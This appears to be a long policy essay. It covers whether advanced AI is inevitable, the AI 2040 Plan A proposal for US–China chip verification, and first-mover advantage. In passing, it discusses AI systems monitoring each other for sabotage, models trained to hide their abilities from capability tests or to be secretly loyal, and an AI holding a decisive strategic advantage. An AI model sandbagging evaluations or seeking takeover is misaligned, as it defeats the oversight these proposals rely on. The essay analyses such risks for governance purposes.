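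Faster electrodes might not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. A keyboard can already carry that much. If they are right, the bottleneck is in the brain, and a better connection would mainly let the computer do more of the thinking, as Hutter predicted.

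The simplest way to keep up is to use the machines, which Butler would have counted as growing another limb, but this works less well than one would expect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI improved the result where people were better, but adding a person tended to worsen it where the AI was better, presumably because people overruled the AI at the wrong moments. The AI systems in these experiments were weak by the standards of late 2026. As AI improves, adding a person will worsen the result on more tasks, unless people get better at knowing when to defer.

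Using AI can also erode the user's skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils and gave some of them a chatbot for mathematics practice. Those pupils solved 48% more practice problems than pupils who never had the chatbot, but did 17% worse in an exam without it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely prevented this harm. Experts can lose skills too. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI. A few months after they began using it in some colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of those they did without it. The study was not randomised, so busier clinics or different patients may explain part of the fall.

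Whether such a doctor has gained power or handed it over depends on what happens when the machine is unavailable or wrong. The doctor finds more growths than before with the AI on but is worse than before with it off, so whoever controls the AI gains some power over the clinic. The Go professionals are in a better position because they remember what they learned and can use it at every tournament without the machine.

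People can depend on a technology without losing power to it, as nearly everyone does with electricity. A person who uses a machine stays in charge as long as they can tell good results from bad ones, and can replace the machine or do without it without too much hardship. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, doesn't need to worry that the supplier will cut it off. But if none of its staff can judge the model's advice any more, having a copy won't help them notice when the advice is bad. They would then be approving decisions they no longer make, and could gradually lose their influence without anyone taking it from them.

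Professional Go has kept its human players because tournament organisers ban outside help and the public wants to watch people. Most other work has no such rule. If a company finds that its AI makes better decisions without a manager's interference, it will be under pressure to remove the manager, and the pressure will grow once a competitor has done so.

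## Is advanced AI inevitable? The Mechanize essay and its critics

Many people believe that competition between companies and between countries makes advanced AI impossible to prevent. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this view at length. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They write about full automation, meaning AI that can replace workers in every job, while most of their critics write about superintelligence. Nearly all the arguments apply to both.

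### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable could mean any of these:

1. Eventual arrival: someone will build it at some time.
2. Arrival by a date: someone will build it within a stated number of years, whatever anyone does.
3. Unstoppability: no feasible agreement could prevent people from building it.

The claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually is the easiest to defend because it sets no deadline, but it also has the fewest practical consequences. In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) compares people who want to build superintelligence now because it will come eventually to a man who knows he will die someday and decides he might as well die now. He suggests attaching a number to the word, so that something is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten years.

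A treaty could prevent advanced AI for a century and then break down, so even a very successful agreement is compatible with its eventual arrival. But even if nobody can stop people from trying to build advanced AI, they won't necessarily succeed. Nobody can stop people from trying to build a perpetual-motion machine either, and all of them will fail. Barnett and colleagues therefore also have to assume that a machine could, in principle, do any task a person can.

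### From the telephone to full automation

The essay begins with cases of simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of producing aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such coincidences the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions come soon after their prerequisites. For example, they estimate from Nvidia's chip revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

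These cases suggest that individual inventors are unimportant. If Bell had given up, Gray would still have had a telephone. But the cases don't show whether people could hold back a technology by acting together, because nobody was trying to stop either man.

The Mechanize essay next cites the convergence of isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over ten thousand years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies will find it whatever their culture.

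In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that the Aztecs did without one of the most useful inventions, since they put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Maya also had no wheeled transport, though they built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. A determinist can answer that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this because people can push carts themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Everyone has wheels today, but the Americas got their carts from Europe, so the invention spread there rather than two societies converging on it. Convergence looks like a strong tendency over thousands of years, which supports the view that advanced AI will arrive eventually but is very little evidence that it will arrive in any particular decade.

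The essay then describes failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such cases that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its adopters quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think full automation will do this because it removes the need for a human worker. Someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once. They therefore expect any country that refuses to use such machines to fall far behind.

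Barnett and colleagues concede that delay or regulation "may be possible", and rule out only giving up the technology altogether. Their argument therefore supports the claim that the technology will arrive eventually and is unstoppable in the weak sense that no agreement to stop it will last forever, but not that it will arrive by any particular date. They want full automation soon partly because it could produce cures for people alive today, and hurrying can help those people only if human decisions affect when it arrives.

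Mechanize has an obvious interest in the conclusion. According to its website, it sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories, which use them to train models to do office work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* puts the potential market at the $18 trillion a year that American workers earn, or about $60 trillion worldwide. The essay ends with a job advertisement. Drago finds this revealing, because people who really believed an outcome was certain would have no need to recruit for it. But that doesn't follow, since a company could be certain that someone will develop the technology and still recruit people so that it can do so first.

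Erdil and Barnett have also disagreed about when full automation will come. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. Erdil has since moved closer to Barnett's view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a rapid intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. He also thinks it is too early to pause AI development, which leaves open whether a pause could work.

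### Testing the rule on its own examples

Human cloning is an apparent counterexample, but it doesn't test the rule because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. A clone of a brilliant physicist would start life as a baby, with the same twenty-year wait that makes embryo selection so slow. Still, no one has credibly reported cloning a person since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, which shows that laws and professional disapproval can hold back a feasible technology for a generation when nobody gains much by defying them. Even then, the restraint may not be perfect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, to general outrage, and a court sent him to prison. Human gene editing remained mostly forbidden after that breach, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single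 violation.

The essay also sets nuclear power aside, because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. But Borretti thinks nuclear power shows that modern societies are quite willing to give up valuable technologies out of caution. He exaggerates when he calls it "effectively illegal everywhere", since more than 400 reactors supply about 9% of the world's electricity and China is building many more. Caution held the technology back in some countries but not in others, as a determinist would expect where the benefit is moderate. By the same reasoning, policy has some room to hold back AI for now, because human workers are still a good substitute for it in many jobs, but that room will shrink as AI gets better and cheaper.

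Attempts to restrict encryption failed more clearly. American law in the 1990s classed strong encryption as a munition. Investigators pursued the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case without charging him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have scrambled telephone calls while letting the authorities listen in, but it gave up on the plan within a few years. Encryption software is small, runs on any computer and costs nothing to copy, so a single leak defeats a ban. People can also copy a finished AI model, but training a leading one requires a building full of scarce chips that may use as much electricity as a city. The encryption case is therefore good evidence that governments can't recall an open-weight model after its release, but poor evidence that they can't prevent its training.

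Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because they have no substitute. Ten states have built them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that at least forty countries had the know-how. By that count, at most a quarter of the capable states built them. Know-how alone is a generous standard, since a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but even if only twenty states were capable, half of them abstained. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only six or seven did.

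The determinist can answer that many of the states that abstained, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection and so got much of the benefit of nuclear weapons without building any. The determinist can also answer that nobody prevented the bomb itself. South Africa is the only state that has given up nuclear weapons it had built, and the world has had them continuously since 1945. The rule is thus good for predicting that somebody will build a technology, but poor for predicting whether a particular state will. This matters for superintelligence because one builder may be enough to put everyone in danger.

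Drago's more basic complaint is that the rule is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say the advantage must have been decisive if people build a technology, and that it wasn't if they don't. One way to test the rule is to ask what governments believed at the time. In the 1950s Sweden's military leaders argued publicly for nuclear weapons, and the country had uranium and capable engineers. It ran a weapons programme for years and then ended it. So a state can decline a weapon its own generals consider vital, though Sweden is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

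### How competition could select technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described in 2015 how competition might produce this kind of determinism, a process he called "military–economic adaptationism". In his account, societies adopt technologies for many reasons, but some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt these tend to grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while those that refuse tend to shrink or eventually adopt them too. Over time these technologies spread everywhere, whether or not anyone wanted that. This is natural selection applied to societies and their tools, except that a society can copy a successful rival without waiting for a new generation.

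Japan's rulers, for example, restricted gunmaking from the seventeenth century, and Japanese guns hardly improved for two hundred years. They could do this because the country was at peace internally and had little contact with possible enemies. In 1853 American warships arrived with far better guns, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Two centuries is a long time to refuse, even if a determinist can read this as proof that refusal fails in the end. The mechanism also depends on conditions that people can change. It requires rivals who can hurt each other, and it weakens if they can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, because competition leaves little choice over centuries and whole continents, while choices may matter a great deal within one country and one decade. AI policy is mostly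 concerned with decades.

### How many builders there are

Borretti doubts that advanced AI is inevitable, mainly because so few people can advance the frontier. He counts two leading companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and keep hiring each other's researchers. Only the United States and China are in the race. He asks how something so centralised can be inevitable, and thinks there was a better case that nuclear proliferation was inevitable, since even a country as poor as North Korea can build a bomb.

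If each of n possible builders independently has a chance q of holding back for as long as an agreement is supposed to last, the chance that all of them hold back is qⁿ, which falls as the number of builders grows.

| Chance that each one holds back | 2 builders | 5 builders | 40 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 13% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 67% |

An agreement among forty builders will probably fail even if each has a 95% chance of keeping it, whereas an agreement among two or five will probably hold. This assumes that builders decide independently. In reality, one country's cheating can lead others to cheat, while good inspections make all of them more reliable.

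The determinist's best reply is that the number of builders won't stay small. A count of two companies already omits Google DeepMind, as well as two Chinese companies whose systems earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad. Training costs also fall quickly. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost less than $1 million in four years, even without cheaper chips. At the much slower rate that Patel and Han found in small experiments, it would still cost about $80 million. An agreement that covered only today's largest companies would therefore miss a growing share of possible builders, unless it also limited chip sales or slowed research on algorithms. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but a ban of about ten years looks more manageable because a halt at the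 frontier would slow the research that makes training cheaper.

People often say that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Borretti replies that if Americans can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and that neither side wants to destroy itself. Whether this works depends on how dangerous the two governments think it is. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 0, winning the race at 10, losing it at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. It believes that a catastrophe has probability p if anyone builds superintelligence. If its rival holds back, building alone is worth

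10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is negative once p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Below that level, the government prefers to build whatever its rival does, and the two are in a classic prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

If the rival builds anyway, holding back has an expected value of −10(1 − p) − 100p = −10 − 90p. Joining the race with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −100p, which is better for any p below 1. So even a government that is very afraid of superintelligence will race if it expects its rival to. The values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For fear to produce restraint, each side also needs a way to see what the other is doing, which a worked-out plan for delay has to provide.

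Borretti is less convincing on economics. He argues that people will lose control of superintelligence and so won't benefit from it, which means its enormous economic value is no reason to expect anyone to build it. But companies act on the profits they expect for themselves. If investors think the danger is small or far off, they will pay for the next model even if Borretti is right that people will eventually lose control.

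### Steering instead of stopping

Drago wants to change which kinds of AI come first more than he wants to stop AI. This approach is usually called differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. His main example is renewable energy. For decades, solar power couldn't compete with coal, but governments subsidized it because of climate change. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the total number produced, so the subsidies helped make today's panels cheap. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity.

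Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this. Solar power provides the same electricity as other sources, so it is a close substitute of the kind their rule allows for. The question is whether advanced AI has a close substitute too. Drago suggests AI that assists people instead of replacing them, along with narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and personal models that each work for one individual. His company, Workshop Labs, builds such personal models. He argues that individual customers greatly outnumber the companies that want to automate, so the makers of assistants can learn faster from their users.

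This could work while people still add something, but it looks doubtful in the long run because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that is better than they are. Drago is aware of this danger and thinks the time to act is now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on tools that help them. He compares what might happen later to the decline of nuclear energy. His plan would buy time for human work more than it would offer a different end point.

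He also thinks the shortage of talent offers a way to slow AI development. Meta reportedly had to raise its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion before the researcher accepted. If so few people can advance the frontier, their refusal to work on it would slow progress. Someone else usually turns up, as with Bell and Gray, but a substitute who arrives three years later still delays the project by three years. Refusal will also have less effect as AI does more of the research.

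Drago's boldest claim is that today's AI is a product of steering. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have made more money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its donors promised a billion dollars without expecting a return. Drago believes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to verify, since other laboratories might have done the same work a few years later. But even a difference of a few years would contradict the idea that AI will arrive on a fixed date whatever anyone does.

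### Whom the idea serves

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who gains from talk of inevitability than on whether it is true. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability". When technology executives tell the public that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He argues that investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to hurt their national champions. Other kinds of AI get less funding, and the prediction comes true because people acted on it. Scholars of technology made the political part of this argument long before. Dotson (2015) calls the antidemocratic tendency of technological determinism well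 recognised, and traces the analysis of its political implications back to 1977.

A determinist can point out that a claim may be both convenient and true. Drug companies profit from the belief that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. One of O'Sullivan's supporting arguments is also weaker now. He notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century, and that the predicted date keeps moving further away, but recently it has been moving closer. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", and a year later Erdil's median for full automation was only 14 years away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

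O'Sullivan's point about self-fulfilling predictions is harder to dismiss, given the payoffs above. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence will build it too, even if both would rather not. Anyone who persuades both sides that superintelligence is inevitable therefore makes it more likely. But by the same logic, better information about the rival could change the outcome, so superintelligence is not inevitable in the way a sunrise is.

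Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. The two Georgetown University political scientists divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that the two sides disagree mainly about history. They write that anyone who believes AGI is on the way has to accept that intelligence without a biological basis is possible and recognisable, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who calls AGI certain has to be certain of all three. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

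Fisher and Severini give examples of failed extrapolations. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that the speed of progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who fit curves do no better. In 2005 Theodore Modis used an S-shaped curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%. Fisher and Severini also distrust expert surveys. The one that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* had a response rate of 31%, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised.

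The determinist has good answers to much of this. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were a far broader group, and they still gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Barnett and colleagues' argument requires only that machines can do the work and that whoever builds them gains a lot, so it doesn't depend on exponential growth or a pattern that runs through all of history. Even with linear progress, machines would eventually be able to do the work. The historical assumptions matter much more for predicting a date, and there Fisher and Severini's caution is justified. Erdil and Patel know the same evidence, but their forecasts differ by about ten years.

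### If it is coming anyway

*Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, accepts that technology largely determines what societies become but rejects the advice to hurry. It argues that an inevitable outcome can be delayed for a long time, just as glaciers have kept some water high above the sea for over a million years. It also argues that the way the outcome comes about matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

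The same reply acknowledges that slowing down would do harm, since children will die of diseases that AI might have cured in time. It argues that Barnett and colleagues should openly defend speed as worth the danger instead of presenting themselves as powerless to change course. By November 2026 many people in the industry were having that argument. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is close and whether to slow frontier AI development deliberately. Erdil and his opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, still disagreed about how soon to act, but Patel reports that both wanted a sensible plan and both thought America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence might require a global treaty.

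## A proposal to delay superintelligence: AI 2040 Plan A

A government that fears superintelligence may still race to build it if it can't see what its rival is doing. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could solve this problem and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or in a tiny group holding power permanently. *AI 2040* calls its new scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction".

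According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040 Plan A* holds that people can't prevent superintelligence forever, only slow it down until the world is ready. It agrees with Barnett and colleagues that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but not that people should hurry it along.

### What the two governments agree

In the scenario, the US president offers China a deal in 2029, when American companies are about a year from superintelligence. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

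The governments don't trust each other, so they begin with chips, which are easier to track than ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The governments first take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed sites that the other side can audit.

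The rules for each data centre depend on what its chips do. Data centres that serve customers operate much as before and keep users' conversations private, but monitoring devices make sure that nobody trains a large model there. At data centres used for training, companies have to publish their methods and a running log of what the chips are doing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls this "total research transparency". A monthly audit gives a company a month to cheat, whereas rival companies, academics and foreign governments could spot a dangerous training run in a public log almost at once. They could also see whether a company or a president was training AI to be secretly loyal to them. Companies would keep only the finished models' weights private, so that terrorists can't remove the safeguards.

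Other researchers think this kind of verification is feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Without the hardware, the two countries could switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they are cold, but this would be far more expensive because customers couldn't use the chips.

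### Ten years of very fast growth

The table shows how the scenario unfolds.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The deal begins, and training stops for about six months while inspectors set up the monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, and the governments hold it at that level |
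| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2040 | Researchers have solved the safety problems, and superintelligence follows |

The economy can grow this fast during the slowdown because governments limit how clever AI systems become but still let companies run more of them. The number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots, whereas a human workforce takes decades to double. Once AI workers outnumber people, the economy grows nearly as fast as their number does.

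The governments eventually cap growth at about one doubling a year, using tradable permits for chips and robots. They do this partly to keep the peace. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The permits also pay for a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Over the 2030s, world output grows about 200-fold, an average of 70% a year.

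These figures are much less reliable than the estimates for verification. They depend on the assumptions that AI can do almost any job and that factories, mines and power stations can expand as fast as demand for chips and robots. If Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, growth would be slower, but the deal could still work.

"AI 2040 Plan A" proposes using the extra years for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In the scenario, AI systems from different companies watch each other for signs of sabotage while researchers learn to train honest ones. Huge numbers of these honest systems then look for alignment methods that would also work for superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could find such methods alone, even in a decade. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the governments can extend the pause.

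Meanwhile, power spreads to more companies and countries. Others catch up because the leaders publish their methods and nobody is allowed to race ahead. By the mid-2030s, several companies in several countries have equally good AI. America gives up its lead in algorithms, but the deal preserves its lead in computing power. Other countries join the deal in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

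### If the agreement breaks down

A deal that broke down could be more dangerous than no deal, because companies would have kept building data centres while it lasted. Kokotajlo suggests that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. "AI 2040 Plan A" therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new chips. One way is to design chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending a code. Another is for each country to build its new data centres near the other, for example America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

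Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, doubts that this threat would deter cheating as well as nuclear weapons deter attack. A government that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, and much of its economy with them, so the rival may gamble that it won't act. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen when the danger is uncertain, and that other countries would then have to hope for the best. He wants governments to suffer if they carry out the threat, so that they do it only to stop something they fear even more. But they would lose more each year as the economy comes to depend on AI, so the threat would become less believable while the growing stock of chips made a breakdown more dangerous.

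Davidson would rather limit new data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal failed, the rivals would need time to build the data centres first. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but prefers his own version because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also let companies use safer designs, even ones that need ten times as much computation.

### Why not dismantle the chip industry?

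If two governments can agree to all this, they could perhaps agree to destroy the chip factories and the machines that supply them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed this and estimated that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Even if the agreement collapsed, there would be time to negotiate a new one.

The AI 2040 team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry is a secret project with, for example, 100,000 chips. Under Plan A it would fall far behind the open projects, but if everyone else had stopped, it could slowly catch up and overtake them while diplomats argued about how to restart. The commenter thought that spies would probably discover such a project and that the other powers would bomb it. Its chips might also wear out after about five years, with no factories to make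 replacements.

The choice between Plan A and a shutdown depends mostly on how long an agreement can last. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Plan A is meant to finish its work before its agreement collapses, whereas a shutdown only postpones the problem unless people use the time well. Kokotajlo says he might switch to a shutdown if he were convinced that agreements could last for decades. He also values what AI could do in the meantime, such as curing diseases.

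### Secret projects

"AI 2040 Plan A" describes a scenario in which China hides a data centre under a hydroelectric power station. The data centre has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, at a time when the world has 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The hidden project therefore has a two-hundredth of the computing power of the open ones. If research speed increases with the square root of computing power, the hidden project would need about 14 years to do what the open projects could do in one year at full speed. If it somehow collected every chip that the inspectors had missed, 1.5% of the world's total, it would need only about six years.

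Kokotajlo argues that if a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies, with far more chips, could do so in a few months. People who think a small project could still succeed quickly should therefore be even more afraid of the present race. This is a good argument for wanting a deal, but it doesn't make the deal any easier to enforce.

Publishing all research makes the problem worse, because a secret project can copy it. Another commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted to criminalize sharing such research. "AI 2040 Plan A" answers that companies will invest less in algorithms if they have to give them away, so most progress will come from adding chips. But academics work hard for the credit of publishing first, and company researchers might do the same. One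 of the plan's authors has reportedly conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

Regulators may not be able to carry out the plan. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagines an American agency of 200 people, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre is harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and rivals copy it before anyone works out that it makes AI more deceptive. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Kaplan's finding that algorithms have dominated recent progress makes this objection more serious. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

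### Who would hold the power

Critics also worry that Plan A would give too much power to whoever enforces it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he finds this criticism frustrating because the plan has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. He thinks the likely alternative is worse, with one to three companies controlling all the best AI and choosing its values in secret.

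This is a good answer to the fear of a world government but a weaker one to the fear of a national dictator. Kokotajlo doesn't think public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. In one of the group's war games, researchers solved alignment, but the American president took power and divided the world with Xi Jinping. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave AI in private hands. If it took over the companies, the commercial competition that is supposed to spread power would disappear.

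China's leaders might have personal reasons to refuse a deal that enriches their citizens, since it could weaken their hold on power. Another commenter replied that losing the race to America would threaten them more. This argument would persuade them only if they believed superintelligence was close and that they were losing. Kokotajlo thinks they probably don't yet believe either.

"AI 2040 Plan A" puts the chance that governments adopt its plan or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, most likely because regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe. He compares this to Russian roulette but thinks racing is more dangerous.

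He also now thinks America should begin by regulating its own companies and then ask China to do the same. For instance, America could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones.

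### Agreements and proposals by December 2026

People who say that no agreement could slow advanced AI may mean that cheating would be too easy or that governments would never sign. Plan A answers the first objection well for a delay of about ten years, because leading AI still depends on chips that inspectors can find and count. It does not support a permanent ban, because training keeps getting cheaper. Plan A offers little about the chance that governments would sign beyond its authors' own low estimate, and nothing governments had agreed to by early December is a reason to raise it.

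On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Plan A depends most on the United States and China, and neither has accepted even these mild commitments.

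Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be fast for a treaty, but the deadline fits Plan A's timetable, in which the deal begins in 2029. Governments could also prepare without committing to a slowdown. The think tank IFP recommends that America use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

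Amodei's proposed freeze on breakthrough models would be much easier to introduce than Plan A, but it would only lengthen each round of improvement. Any such rule also has to define which models it covers. Kaplan's December paper on measuring capabilities for "pacing the frontier" shows that a rule covering only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Regulators would do better to test what a model can do, as Plan A's capability ceiling requires, but they would need tests that a company can't pass by training its model to hide its abilities.

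## Does the first to superintelligence win everything? The nuclear monopoly and the US-China race

If the United States and China never agree on a deal like Plan A, one of them, or a company in one of them, will probably reach superintelligence first. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the winner might have a decisive strategic advantage and be able to take over the world. The advantage could come from technology, money, military strength or something else, and a government, a company or the AI itself could hold it.

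Whether a leader gets that far depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts, Bostrom's term for the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none will be far ahead. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

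Even with such an advantage, people might not create a singleton, because they can't be sure of success, object to the loss of life or disagree among themselves. Bostrom expects an AI to have fewer reasons to hold back, since it could estimate its chances better and would have no generals or voters to persuade.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one some months behind the other, and capability doubles at regular intervals. Then

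leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 2⁶ = 64 if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 week | 20 | 8,000 | 67 million |

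The advantage doesn't grow as long as both projects keep doubling at the same rate. Whatever the leader can do today, the follower can do in six months, so the leader has only that long to turn the advantage into something permanent. (If the doublings themselves speed up, the advantage does grow.)

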